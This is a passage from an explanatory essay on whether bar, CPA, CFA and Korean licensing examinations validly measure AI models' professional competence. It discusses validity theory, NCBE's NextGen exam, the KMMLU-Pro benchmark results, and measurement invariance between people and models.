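# Professional Examinations in Law, Accounting and Finance as Tests of AI Competence

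## Professional examinations and what makes a score valid

A professional examination is a test that a person must pass to enter a profession or earn its credential. In the United States, lawyers take the bar examination, accountants the examination for certified public accountants (CPAs), and many investment analysts the three examinations of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme. Large language models, working alone or with tools such as search and a calculator, now pass the examinations in all three fields. Since OpenAI reported in 2023 that its model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar examination, people have cited such passes as evidence that models are fit for legal and financial work.

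Suppose a model passes the bar or the CPA examination. A client wants to know whether to rely on its advice about a contract. A firm wants to know whether it can write the first draft of a brief or an audit memo, and a regulator has to decide whether the public needs protection from the resulting work. Each wants to infer something about the model's work from its score, but the inferences are not all the same.

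### The three examinations

The bar examination discussed here is the Uniform Bar Examination, which the redesigned NextGen bar examination began to replace in 2026. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) coordinates the Uniform Bar Examination, and 41 jurisdictions used it in 2025, according to *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)* (2026), a statistics page in NCBE's magazine, The Bar Examiner. Half of the score comes from 200 multiple-choice questions, each of which requires the candidate to apply a legal rule to a short set of facts. Six half-hour essays make up another 30%. The last 20% comes from two 90-minute performance tasks, which simulate legal work that needs a good deal of analysis and little memorised law.

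NCBE scores the multiple-choice part, and the jurisdictions grade the writing. NCBE then converts the written grades to the multiple-choice scale and calculates a total out of 400. Each jurisdiction sets its own passing score, the lowest score at which it treats a candidate as minimally competent. Passing scores range from 260 (in Minnesota and Utah, for example) to 270 (in Texas and Pennsylvania). The average score in 2025 was 278.6.

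The CPA examination has four sections of four hours each, according to Baruch College's *The CPA Examination* (2025). Candidates take three Core sections and choose one of three Discipline sections. AICPA (the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which prepares and scores the examination) explains that this choice does not restrict what a CPA may do later, since every route leads to the same licence. Each section mixes multiple-choice questions with task-based simulations, which are small case studies. The question counts below come from AICPA's *Learn what to study for the CPA Exam* (2025) and the pass rates from its *Learn more about CPA Exam scoring and pass rates* (2025).

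| Section | Type | Multiple-choice questions | Simulations | Pass rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing and Attestation | Core | 78 | 7 | 45.8% |
| Financial Accounting and Reporting | Core | 50 | 7 | 39.6% |
| Taxation and Regulation | Core | 72 | 8 | 62.6% |
| Business Analysis and Reporting | Discipline | 50 | 7 | 38.1% |
| Information Systems and Controls | Discipline | 82 | 6 | 58.0% |
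| Tax Compliance and Planning | Discipline | 68 | 7 | 73.9% |

The two kinds of question count equally, except in Information Systems and Controls, where multiple choice counts for 60%. To pass a section, a candidate needs 75 on a scale from 0 to 99. The scoring formulas take the difficulty of each question into account, and AICPA warns against reading the score as a percentage. A model that gets 75% of a set of practice questions right could therefore be above or below the passing score.

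The CFA programme has three levels. Level I has 180 free-standing multiple-choice questions with three options each, and candidates get about 90 seconds per question, according to CFA Institute's *CFA® Program Level I exam*. At Level II, candidates read 22 short case descriptions, called vignettes, and answer 88 multiple-choice questions about them, according to CFA Institute's *CFA® Program Level II exam*.

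Only Level III of the CFA exam requires written answers. CFA Institute's *CFA® Program Level III exam* describes a format of 11 sets of multiple-choice questions and 11 sets of constructed-response questions, which candidates answer in their own words or figures. In one sample question, the candidate must pick which of three bonds best meets an adviser's objective and justify the choice. For calculations, the correct number earns full credit without any working. Charterholders grade the constructed responses and machines grade the rest, according to CFA Institute's *Where Theory Meets Practice*. The passing scores for Levels I, II and III are 1,600, 2,600 and 3,600, and the maximum scores are 1,900, 2,900 and 3,900.

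The bar and CPA examinations are licensing examinations, which the law requires, while the CFA charter is a credential, not a licence. *3 Things to Know About Financial Designations*, a guide from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, explains that giving financial advice or selling securities requires registration with a regulator, whereas a private organisation sets the terms of a designation such as the CFA. FINRA adds that a designation should never be the only reason to choose an investment professional. A model that passes all three CFA levels has therefore met a standard that no regulator set, and that many people who manage money never attempted to meet.

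### What validity means

The standard reference on whether a test score supports a conclusion is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Psychological Association publishes jointly with the American Educational Research Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. The first chapter of the 2014 edition, *Validity*, defines validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for the proposed uses of those scores.

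On this definition, validity belongs to a particular use of a score, not to the test itself, and the chapter calls the phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. Evidence that a mathematics test places pupils in the right course does not show that the same test is a sound basis for promoting them, let alone for evaluating their teachers. Similarly, using a bar examination score to judge a model requires its own evidence, even if the examination is valid for its usual purpose.

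The chapter also says that anyone who proposes a use the test's developer has not supported is responsible for supplying the evidence. NCBE built the bar examination to help states decide which law graduates to admit, and AICPA describes its examination in terms of the minimum knowledge and skill a person needs for initial licensure. A vendor who cites a model's pass as a reason to buy the model is proposing a new use. The vendor must therefore supply the evidence, and pointing to NCBE's or AICPA's decades of work on human candidates is not enough.

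What would the evidence look like? Two kinds matter most here.

Content evidence shows that the questions cover the knowledge and skills the job requires. Developers of licensing examinations usually start with a practice analysis, a survey of what practitioners do and need to know, and then have experts judge how well the questions represent the results. NCBE completed practice analyses in 2012 and 2019, according to a note by Rosemary Reshetar, its director of assessment and research, in Kraus (2022).

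Predictive evidence shows that scores correlate with later performance at work. An employer could collect it by testing everyone it hires, ignoring the scores for two years, and then comparing them with supervisors' ratings. A test can sample a subject faithfully without predicting who will do the job well, and it can also predict job performance for reasons that have little to do with what it covers.

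Licensing examinations rest on content evidence, as their defenders acknowledge. Kane (2009), a retrospective by the psychometrician Michael Kane on his eight years as NCBE's director of research, gives three reasons for not judging a bar examination by how well it predicts success in legal practice. Success is hard to define because lawyers do many different things. The available measures, such as income or disciplinary records, depend more on character and personality than on the competence that the examination tests. People who fail cannot practise, so nobody can compare their work with that of people who pass.

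Kane concludes that the examination supports only the modest claim that the knowledge and skills it covers are necessary but not sufficient for competent practice. For example, lawyers who don't know contract law endanger their clients, but knowing it isn't enough to make someone a good lawyer.

These excuses are reasonable for lawyers but weaker for models. The last does not apply to them, because no law stops a researcher from giving a failing model and a passing model the same closed files and comparing the results. Anyone who wants to sell or buy a model could therefore collect the predictive evidence that has been so hard to obtain for people.

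### From an answer to a decision

For Kane, the validity of a bar score depends on a chain of inferences from the score to a conclusion about the candidate's readiness for practice. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, names four inferences. Scoring turns what the candidate did into a number. Generalisation treats that number as a sign of how the candidate would do on all questions of the kind. Extrapolation moves from there to real-world performance, and the implications inference moves from there to a decision. The conclusion is only as sound as the weakest inference, and *Validity* stresses that strong evidence for one does not reduce the need for evidence about the others.

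An invented question in the style of the bar examination shows how this works. A tool dealer sends a contractor a signed letter offering ten drills at a fixed price and promising to keep the offer open for two weeks. The contractor pays nothing for that promise. After a week the dealer telephones to withdraw the offer, and the next day the contractor accepts it. Is there a contract? Two of the four options are no, either because an offeror may withdraw at any time before acceptance or because the contractor gave nothing in return for the promise. Both would be good answers in an ordinary case. But American commercial law makes an exception for a merchant who promises in a signed writing to hold an offer to sell goods open, so the correct option is yes, because of that exception.

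When a human candidate picks the right option, a machine records a point. The scoring inference assumes that the score captures what matters in the performance. This is fairly safe for the human candidate, who sat in a supervised room, had a little under two minutes for the question and gave one answer. A guess had a one in four chance of being right, but lucky guesses do not matter much over 200 questions.

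When a model takes the exam, the tester chooses most of these conditions. The tester may try several wordings of the instructions and report the best result, have the model answer many times and take the most common answer, or give it a search engine. Essays make the score harder to establish because the states' trained graders do not ordinarily mark a model's essays. The tester has to find other graders, then estimate where the total would have fallen on a scale that depends on the human candidates at a particular sitting.

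**Generalisation.** A point on one question matters because the question stands in for hundreds of others that the examiners could have chosen. CFA Institute's *Understanding your exam results* explains that with an unlimited number of questions under ideal conditions, the examiners would eventually find a candidate's true ability, and that a real score estimates it from a sample. The quality of the estimate depends on the exam's reliability, which is how consistent scores are across different sets of questions or graders, measured from 0 to 1. Kane reports a reliability of about 0.9 for the bar examination's multiple-choice part, about 0.7 for the written part and a little over 0.9 for the two together.

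Those figures come from law graduates' scores. A reliability coefficient compares the error in each score with the spread of scores among the candidates, so it depends on who takes the test as well as on the test itself. Measuring the exam's reliability for models requires recalculating the coefficient from models' scores.

A graduate who gets the drill question right will very probably get it right again when the merchant is a florist and the promise runs for ten days. A model might not, because its training data may have included the original question or a close copy, a problem known as contamination, or because it may have relied on a cue in the wording of the options. How often this happens may well differ between models, and it has to be measured separately because it cannot be determined from the score alone.

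**Extrapolation.** Suppose the contractor now takes the problem to a lawyer. Nobody tells the lawyer that it concerns a merchant's written offer, and there are no answer options. The contractor has no drills on the building site and brings only a folder of emails and a vague memory of the telephone call. A competent lawyer asks to see the letter, notices whether the dealer signed it, checks the state's law and works out whether ten drills are worth a lawsuit.

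The examination covers part of the competence needed to practise, more through the essays and performance tasks than through multiple choice. It leaves out a great deal, and its designers rely on other checks to fill the gap. Kane leaves the assessment of extended pieces of work to law schools, and of integrity to the character review that every applicant undergoes. This gap is called construct underrepresentation. A construct is the quality that a test is meant to measure, here competence to practise, and a test underrepresents it when it omits important parts.

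The gap between what a professional exam tests and what the work requires is tolerable with human candidates because they acquire the untested abilities elsewhere. A law graduate who can answer an exam question has also spent three years in law school, can remember on Thursday what a client said on Monday, and has a basic understanding of what a client is. A model with the same score has no degree and has not been through a character review. It may still have the untested abilities, and many current models plainly have some of them, but the evidence for that has to come from observing models doing work that requires them.

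**Implications.** The final inference leads to the state's decision to admit the candidate. That decision depends on the passing score, which is partly a matter of policy. A candidate who scores 264 passes in Minnesota and fails in Texas, with the same knowledge of merchants' offers in both. When the Washington Supreme Court lowered that state's passing score to 260 for the February 2026 sitting, people who had scored between 260 and 265 since July 2020 became eligible to apply for admission with those scores, according to The Bar Examiner.

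Examiners also set passing scores with human candidates in mind. CFA Institute uses the modified Angoff method to recommend its passing scores, in which experts estimate how a barely competent candidate would do on each question. The experts assume that this candidate finds the same questions hard as other people do. A model might easily answer the most obscure questions but miss an easy one, so it could pass without the kind of competence the experts had in mind.

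No state admits a model to the bar, but a firm must still decide how to use one. The firm might let the model draft a letter that a lawyer will check, or let it advise the contractor with nobody checking. The second use requires far stronger evidence than the first, and a passing score was never meant to help a firm choose between them.

### Three positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what a model's pass shows. Some hold that professional examinations are a good measure of models, because the professions built them to separate competent people from incompetent ones and no other test has such a clear human standard. Others hold that tests calibrated on people do not measure models at all. They argue that scores can be compared across groups only under measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same underlying ability have the same distribution of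 scores whatever their group, and that nobody has shown this holds between people and models. Still others treat a pass as only a minimum requirement, so failing counts against a model but passing just justifies examining it more closely.

The examining bodies have reason to favour the last of these. When CFA Institute (2025) announced its Level II results for August 2025, its managing director for education, Chris Wiese, said that a model's pass does not amount to the applied judgement, ethical orientation or accountability that the institute requires of charterholders. That may be right, but he gave no evidence for his further claim that no algorithm can replicate these qualities. If a pass does not show judgement in a model, it is also unclear how much it shows in the 44% of human candidates who passed the same examination that month.

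## The case for judging models by professional examinations

Examiners have spent decades defending licensing tests against critics who doubt that the tests identify good practitioners. Anyone who treats a model's pass as good evidence of competence can use most of the same arguments, so it makes sense to look first at how well they hold for human candidates.

### What examiners claim for people

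Kane's *The Role of Licensure Tests*, published in The Bar Examiner, defines competence as the ability to use professional knowledge, skill and judgement to solve the kinds of problems that arise in practice. By this definition, a graduate who can recite contract law but can't use it to help a client with a broken contract is not competent.

Kane says that watching candidates at work would probably be the best way to test them if it were feasible, but he thinks it isn't in a field as broad as law. One difficulty is that doing well on one task is weak evidence of doing well on the next, even when the two are similar. A student may research one legal issue superbly and miss the point of a related one. The National Board of Medical Examiners spent three years trying to develop a reliable test of medical students at the bedside. It found that when two observers rated the same student in two different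 situations, they agreed no more often than they would have by chance. Averaging over many observations would solve the problem, but legal work takes too long for that. Supervisors also keep beginners away from risky cases, where the public most needs protection.

Examiners therefore test small, critical pieces of the work. A trial may last for weeks, but it takes a minute to answer a question about how defence counsel should respond to something the prosecutor has just asked. Kane wants examiners to choose pieces where a mistake would hurt someone and a written test can measure the skill fairly. These conditions favour rare problems that are dangerous to miss over routine ones such as scheduling.

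In a 2009 column in The Bar Examiner, Susan Case, then NCBE's director of testing, responded to a complaint that research on the bar examination neglected whether scores predict success as a lawyer. Case replied that the examination is meant to test whether candidates can apply their knowledge and skills to the facts given to them on the day, not to predict how they will do later. Law schools do use their admission test to make predictions, which they can check against first-year grades, but legal practice has no comparable measure. Case added that if many new lawyers did poor work, the cause might be a passing score that was too low rather than the questions.

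If the claim is only about candidates' present knowledge and skill, the right support is evidence about what the examination covers, and there is no need to track their later careers.

This is a good reason not to judge the bar examination by lawyers' incomes, but a weaker reason to ignore their work entirely, because the examiners' claim is partly a prediction. Case herself argues that lawyers who lack the tested competence would put clients at risk, and a study of lawyers in Nevada has since tried to check that modest prediction.

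### How NCBE built the NextGen bar examination

The strength of content evidence depends on the work done to establish it. *A Case for Valid and Nondiscriminatory Bar Exams* (2020) credits the examiners with better questions and more reliable scores, but finds them less successful at matching the test to the competence that today's practice requires. NCBE has tried to improve that match with the NextGen examination, and its May 2026 report, *The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination*, describes the process.

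A task force consulted judges, practitioners, teachers and admissions officials, some of whom worried that certain multiple-choice questions demanded more than a new lawyer needs to know. It then ran a practice analysis to measure how often new lawyers perform each task and how critical the task is. Expert panels used the results to recommend a design for the bar exam.

The resulting blueprint covers eight areas of law, such as contracts and evidence, and seven skills, such as legal research, negotiation and advising clients. Candidates answer 120 standalone multiple-choice questions, which make up 49% of the score. Another 21% comes from six sets of questions, each based on a shared set of facts, and the remaining 30% comes from three performance tasks of about an hour each. Candidates must remember the law for some topics, while the examination supplies it for others.

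NCBE pilot-tested the questions in 2022 and 2023, then revised unclear prompts and marking guides. In January 2024, more than 4,000 final-year students and recent graduates from 88 law schools took two-hour trial papers. Graders marked their written answers against fixed criteria rather than ranking them against one another, as the old method had.

In October 2024, more than 2,000 people who had taken the July bar examination sat a complete nine-hour prototype. NCBE used their results to create a new score scale of 500 to 750. To find a passing score, it convened a panel that used the modified Angoff method, as CFA Institute does. The panel also used the Hofstee method, in which panellists also say what failure rates they would accept. NCBE then matched the prototype scores to the same people's July scores by equipercentile linking, which pairs two scores when equal shares of people fall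 below them. The old passing scores of 260 to 270 corresponded to 610 to 620 on the new scale, and NCBE recommended this new range for passing scores.

The last trial, a beta test in January 2026, used the final software and grading system. Of the 1,512 people who started, 1,500 finished.

| | Prototype, October 2024 | Beta test, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 625.0 | 617.5 |
| Reliability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
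| Standard error of measurement | 11.33 points | 11.54 points |
| Share scoring 610 or more | 65.5% | 61.0% |
| Share scoring 620 or more | 52.9% | 47.5% |
| Agreement between graders on performance tasks | 95% | 77% |

NCBE concluded that the examination was ready. Ten jurisdictions then prepared to give it for the first time in July 2026, according to The Bar Examiner (2026).

The figures are respectable, though less clear-cut than NCBE's summary suggests. NCBE notes that reliability above 0.90 generally counts as strong, then describes 0.87 as strong too. The standard error, the typical distance between a candidate's score and the average they would get over many sittings, is larger than the whole recommended range of passing scores. A candidate whose long-run average is 615 would score between about 603 and 627 two times out of three, so luck decides many results near the passing score.

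An old score of 260 or 270 also corresponded to a lower new score in the beta test than in the prototype. NCBE attributes this to people making less effort on a test that did not count, which is plausible. If that explanation is wrong, a state that replaces 260 with 610 has unintentionally made its examination slightly harder to pass.

None of this evidence concerns how lawyers perform after they qualify. NCBE cites "outcome modeling" to support its passing scores, but the outcomes modeled are pass rates. Under the standard that Kane and Case set, this gap is not a defect. The surveys, panels and trials give good reason to believe that the questions are relevant to a new lawyer's work and that the scores are fairly consistent.

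### The same argument for models

A developer that writes its own test for a model chooses the questions and the passing score, and it can quietly drop a test on which the model does badly. A licensing body makes these choices for reasons unrelated to selling models. More than 10,000 people took part in the studies, surveys and trials behind the NextGen examination, and very few AI benchmarks are likely to have had that much scrutiny.

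The standard is also public, so anyone can look up what the bar examination covers and what score each state requires. Even a client who has never heard of an AI benchmark knows roughly what it means to pass the bar. Human results are available for comparison, so when a model passes the CFA examinations, as several have, a reader can find out what share of human candidates passed. And because examiners write new questions for each sitting, the test doesn't become outdated as a fixed benchmark does.

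Above all, these examinations test knowledge that any adviser needs, whether a person or a program, whatever else the job requires. For example, an adviser who doesn't know that a merchant's signed promise can keep an offer open will give bad advice to a contractor asking about an offer for drills.

Another argument is consistency. Society lets people rely on a new lawyer partly because of a test score, without any evidence that the score predicts the quality of that lawyer's work. It would be odd to give the same score no weight when a model gets it.

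### Korea's licensing examinations as a benchmark

KMMLU-Pro is the most thorough attempt to put this argument into practice. In *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) built this benchmark of 2,822 multiple-choice questions from the examinations for 14 professions that require a licence in Korea. Four of the professions are in law (lawyer, patent attorney, labour attorney and judicial scrivener, who prepares legal documents), three in tax and accounting, two in valuation and insurance claims, and five in medicine and pharmacy.

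The Korean government publishes past exam papers, so the team could download most of the questions with their official answers. It had 23 people correct the scanned text, at a cost of about $14,000, and needed no experts to write questions or check answers. Most of the team works at LG AI Research, which develops its own models, so a developer chose the licences and decided which questions to leave out. But it did not write the questions or the pass rules, and the best LG model in the comparison qualified for only six licences.

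Hong and colleagues promise to replace the questions every year with those from the latest examinations. The first edition took its questions for lawyers, physicians, dentists and pharmacists from existing datasets, so the benchmark was not entirely new when it appeared.

The pass rule follows the official one. For most licences, a candidate needs at least 40% in every subject and an average of at least 60%. Judicial scriveners need only the 40% in each subject. The lawyers' examination has no fixed passing score, because a set proportion of candidates pass each time, so the usual cut-off of 54.22% serves as the pass mark. A model that beats this figure has outscored a certain share of human candidates, but has not necessarily reached a level that experts judged sufficient.

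The table gives some of the results. "Reasoning" marks a mode in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers.

| Model | Questions correct | Licences passed, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 78.1% | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 77.7% | 12 |
| o3 | 73.6% | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.0% | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.3% | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68.1% | 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | 38.3% | 1 |

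The pass rule reveals weaknesses that an average score hides. Three models, including Llama 4 Maverick, answered more than 85% of the pharmacists' questions correctly but still failed because they did not know enough Korean pharmacy law. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 79% on the accountants' examination but also failed, presumably because it scored below 40% in one subject. A pharmacist who knows the drugs but not the rules for dispensing them is a danger to customers, and the profession designed its examination to fail such candidates long before anyone gave it to a model.

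Comparisons with translated questions also support the case for professional examinations. Models performed about as well on Korean translations of American medical questions as on Korean medical examinations. In law, they scored much higher on the translated questions than on the Korean examinations, but those questions test knowledge of American law, which is of little use to a client in Seoul.

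Results from more recent models support this. SKT's *A.X K2* describes an open-weight model that the Korean telecoms company released in July 2026. The model scored 80.5% on KMMLU-Pro, higher than every model in the 2025 comparison. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, beat it by more than five points on a test of graduate-level science but trailed it by seven on the Korean licensing questions. A buyer who wanted advice on Korean tax would have learned something from the licensing questions that the science test could not show.

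The examinations give useful information about models, but a single pass is weaker evidence. Only one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, passed the lawyers' examination. The cut-off was 54.22% of 150 questions, so it needed 82 correct answers, and it got 84 (56%). Without the reasoning mode, it got 80 and failed. Chance alone typically moves a score on a test of that length by about six questions.

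Some scores also reflect things the examiners did not intend to measure. On questions written in Korean, Llama 4 Scout scored 58% with English instructions and 29% with the same instructions in Korean. With the Korean instructions, it did not give its final answer in the required form. A human candidate who kept doing this would lose marks too, but the lower score would not show that the candidate knew less law.

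Hong and colleagues acknowledge that KMMLU-Pro is restricted to text and multiple choice. They left out images that they could not turn into words, as well as the written papers that many of these professions set at a later stage, so a "pass" covers only the part of the examination that a machine can mark. They conclude that the benchmark cannot fully assess professional competence, which is in tension with their claim elsewhere in the paper that it reveals each model's practical strengths.

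The pass rule is the most informative part of the KMMLU-Pro benchmark, but it tends to be left out when scores are reported to the public. SKT lists its model's score among tests of Korean and gives only the percentage, not the number of licences passed. Edaily, a Korean business newspaper, called the benchmark a test of Korean language comprehension. SKT also warns users not to make the model the sole or primary basis for legal decisions.

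### Where the argument needs a human candidate

The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the view that a pass shows competence. Qwen3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, answered 38% of all the questions correctly. Nobody would let it treat patients or dispense medicine, but it met the pass rule for one of the medical and pharmacy licences.

The Korean examiners made no mistake, and their content evidence applies fully to models. Content evidence concerns how the questions relate to the job, which stays the same whoever answers. If the questions are relevant to a pharmacist's work when a graduate takes the test, they are relevant when a model takes it. However, the inference from answering the questions to being able to do the job does not carry over from graduates to models.

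Examiners can usually assume that a person who answers correctly on paper could also do so in practice. In the question about defence counsel, the candidate reads the problem in print, whereas counsel in court has to notice it as the witness is about to answer. A law graduate who knows the right response will often manage this, after following conversations since childhood and spending years hearing lawyers argue. Someone would have to check whether a model that knows the right response can do the same.

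A model also lacks the law degree and character review that make up for what the test leaves out. The gap may be wider than Kane's definition suggests, because people disagree about what minimum competence includes. *Building a Better Bar*, a project of IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, divides it into 12 components. One is an understanding of the basic concepts in many subjects, which a written test can measure well. Another is the ability to act professionally and follow the rules of conduct. A test can show whether a candidate knows those rules, but it can hardly show whether the candidate will follow them when a client pushes for something else.

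Kane would have preferred to observe practice directly, and closed files make that possible with models. One of his difficulties remains, because somebody has to judge the work and experts disagree about what good legal work looks like. Examinations have an advantage here because a multiple-choice question has a fixed answer, and that is a good reason to keep using them alongside other evidence.

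Professional examinations are a poor basis for ranking models by score, although most people use them that way. Kane explains that licensing is not meant to rank practitioners by the quality of their service, and that knowing more of the tested material than a job requires does not necessarily improve performance. A model that scores 95% on the bar examination may well give better advice than one that scores 80%, but the examiners have never claimed that such a difference in scores indicates better advice, even among human candidates.

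Defenders can reply that models, like people, tend to be better at using the law if they can answer hard questions about it. They may be right, particularly about the strongest current models. But a practice analysis cannot support this claim, because it is a survey of what lawyers do and does not measure whether the two abilities occur together in models.

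## The case that tests made for people do not measure models

The most sweeping objection to giving models professional examinations is based on the idea that abilities that occur together in people may not occur together in models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, call on researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and to develop tests for AI instead.

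They compare a model's score to the reading from a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero would not mean it was dead. An examination score can be just as meaningless, they argue, because test developers write questions for a particular population, try them on a sample of that population, discard the ones that work badly, and use the results to decide what each score means. NCBE did this with law students and recent graduates. Nobody would give the SAT, an American college admission test, to young children, because its developers built it for older adolescents. Someone would first have to establish what a score means for test-takers outside the intended population.

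Sühr and colleagues give two reasons why a test made for people may not measure models. The questions may relate to the ability differently in models than in people, or the ability, as psychologists have defined it for people, may not exist in the same form in models.

### Measurement invariance

Psychometricians assume that answers reflect a trait that nobody can observe directly. In the simple version that Sühr and colleagues use, the score on one question is

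X = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the trait, for example knowledge of contract law. The loading, λ, is how many points the expected score rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept, α, is the expected score of someone whose trait is zero, which by convention is the population average, so easier questions have higher intercepts. The last term, ε, is noise from things like a misread word or a lucky guess. If a question about merchants' offers has a high loading, people who know contract law do much better on it than people who don't. If its loading is near zero, the answer is almost no evidence of the candidate's knowledge.

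Measurement invariance is the condition that this relationship is the same in every group. Sühr and colleagues take their definition from the psychometrician William Meredith, who published it in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the distribution of scores, y is any level of the trait and g is any group. Invariance means that test-takers who know the same amount of contract law have the same distribution of scores, whether they are people or models. Models should still score higher on an invariant examination if they know more law than graduates. Invariance fails if a graduate and a model with the same knowledge have different chances of getting a question right, perhaps because the graduate is tired by question 180 and the model is not.

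Researchers cannot observe the trait ξ, so they test for invariance indirectly, through factor analysis. If two questions share only the trait, the covariance of their scores equals the product of their loadings times the variance of the trait. On a standardised scale, two questions with loadings of 0.6 should correlate at 0.36, and two with loadings of 0.25 at about 0.06. With three or more questions, researchers can estimate the loadings from the correlations. They do this separately for each group, and if the loadings or intercepts differ by more than chance would explain, the test is not invariant. A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings, so a question may be easier for one group as long as it tracks the trait equally well in both.

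As their example, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a personality test, the 60-statement Big Five Inventory-2, 100 times at a setting that let its answers vary. One statement, which describes the respondent as inventive, is meant to measure open-mindedness. Among 470 people, its loading on that trait was 0.60, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation in answers (0.60 squared). In GPT-4's answers, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained only about 6%, and the statement was almost as closely related to neuroticism. Sühr and colleagues had to drop 18 other statements because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

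This is weak evidence about professional examinations. The human loadings describe how 470 people differ, whereas GPT-4's describe how one model's answers vary between runs. A person who filled in the same questionnaire 100 times might well produce an odd pattern too. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating one model as a population is disputable. They add that other ways of creating variation, such as telling the model to answer in character, did not produce invariance either.

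Professional exams also differ from personality tests in a more basic way, because their questions have right answers. A model that picks the correct option in a question about merchants' offers has at least answered a legal question correctly, whereas a model that describes itself as inventive has shown very little.

In *Position*, Sühr and colleagues write that testing models on the bar examination encourages misplaced trust. They mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented, but they give no evidence that a bar examination result had influenced those lawyers.

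### What a score predicts about an untested skill

Suppose an examination tests legal recall, but a law firm also needs fact investigation, which means finding out what happened from clients, witnesses and documents. Suppose also that the two skills correlate at 0.5 among people and 0.1 among models (both numbers are invented). If both skills are measured in standard deviations from the group's average, the best prediction of the untested skill is the score on the tested one times the correlation.

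| Invented example | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between recall and investigation | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Recall score, in standard deviations above the mean | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted investigation skill, in standard deviations above the mean | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of being an above-average investigator | 72% | 54% |

In the last row, both skills are assumed to follow a normal distribution. A good recall score is useful evidence of how well a person investigates, but for a model it predicts that skill little better than chance.

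The examination in this example could be perfectly invariant, because it may measure recall equally well in people and models. The problem is the relationship between recall and investigative skill, which Meredith's definition does not cover. A firm could therefore have proof of measurement invariance and still not know whether to trust a model with an investigation. Even if the correlation between the two skills is low, the average model might investigate better than most lawyers, but the examination would be a poor way to find out which models investigate well.

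The figure of 0.1 is probably much too low for the abilities that AI benchmarks test. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews two earlier analyses in which the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.56 across 29 models and 0.73 across 591. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, in which a single factor explains 75% of the variation. On this evidence, a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others.

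This supports drawing broad conclusions from an examination score, but perhaps less than it seems to. Kearns argues that the common factor is largely a stand-in for size, since larger models do better at most things. A correlation that depends on comparing tiny models with huge ones may be much weaker among the few leading models that a law firm would consider. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025), which groups benchmarks by how similarly they rank more than 80 models, also finds that abilities closely related in people are not necessarily closely related in models. Answering written benchmark questions is also not much like interviewing a reluctant client. The correlation between legal recall and fact investigation in models could be 0.1 or 0.7, and the only way to find out is to test models on fact investigation.

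It is unclear what group the average in such a calculation would describe. The law graduates who sit the bar examination in a given July are a definite group. Kearns doubts that models form a population in the same sense, because companies may release only those that do well in internal tests and the set of available models changes so fast. Sühr and colleagues raise the same difficulty. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are adaptations of a few originals, so counting them as 4,500 separate test-takers would be misleading.

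### Examinations that favour what models do well

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion in 2023 without the mathematics. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they object that lawyers don't spend all day answering bar examination questions. They argue that the examination gives too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to practical skills, because these are much harder to test in a standardised way.

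Kane says something similar about human candidates, as do many critics of the bar examination. Narayanan and Kapoor add that this imbalance favours models. Models are best at remembering large amounts of text, so the examination overweights their main strength and leaves out much of what they might do badly. Recall is also weaker evidence of other abilities in a model than in a person, because the model has not spent years in law school.

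Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that any two bar examination questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's work. Training on a large amount of examination material could therefore raise a model's score more than its usefulness, even if none of the actual questions were in the data (they suspected that some were). Human candidates also practise on old papers, but on far fewer. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather see researchers test models on the real tasks of a profession and study professionals who use AI in their work.

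Their argument is persuasive about the direction of the bias, but they do not measure its size, which is likely to vary between examinations. The NextGen bar examination, for example, should favour recall less than its predecessor because it gives candidates some of the law. They also claim that models can get by with shallow reasoning, but they were judging GPT-4, and applying that claim to the models of 2026 would need new evidence.

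In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, an OECD chapter from the time of GPT-3, Davis adds that test designers leave out abilities they can take for granted in people. His example is a program that can explain what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but not whether a watermelon can be folded. Current models can probably answer questions like that. Davis also points out that no test rewards a candidate for answering "I don't know", and this example has aged better. A model that always answers confidently loses no marks for it, even though the same habit could do a lot of harm in a lawyer's office.

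### Are the same questions hard for people and models?

Davis also argues that examiners' careful calibration of difficulty does not apply to AI. Researchers can check this directly. In the Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing right-or-wrong questions, a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A question's difficulty is a single number that applies to everyone. If an examination is invariant between people and models, the order of its questions by difficulty should therefore be the same for both groups, apart from sampling error. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

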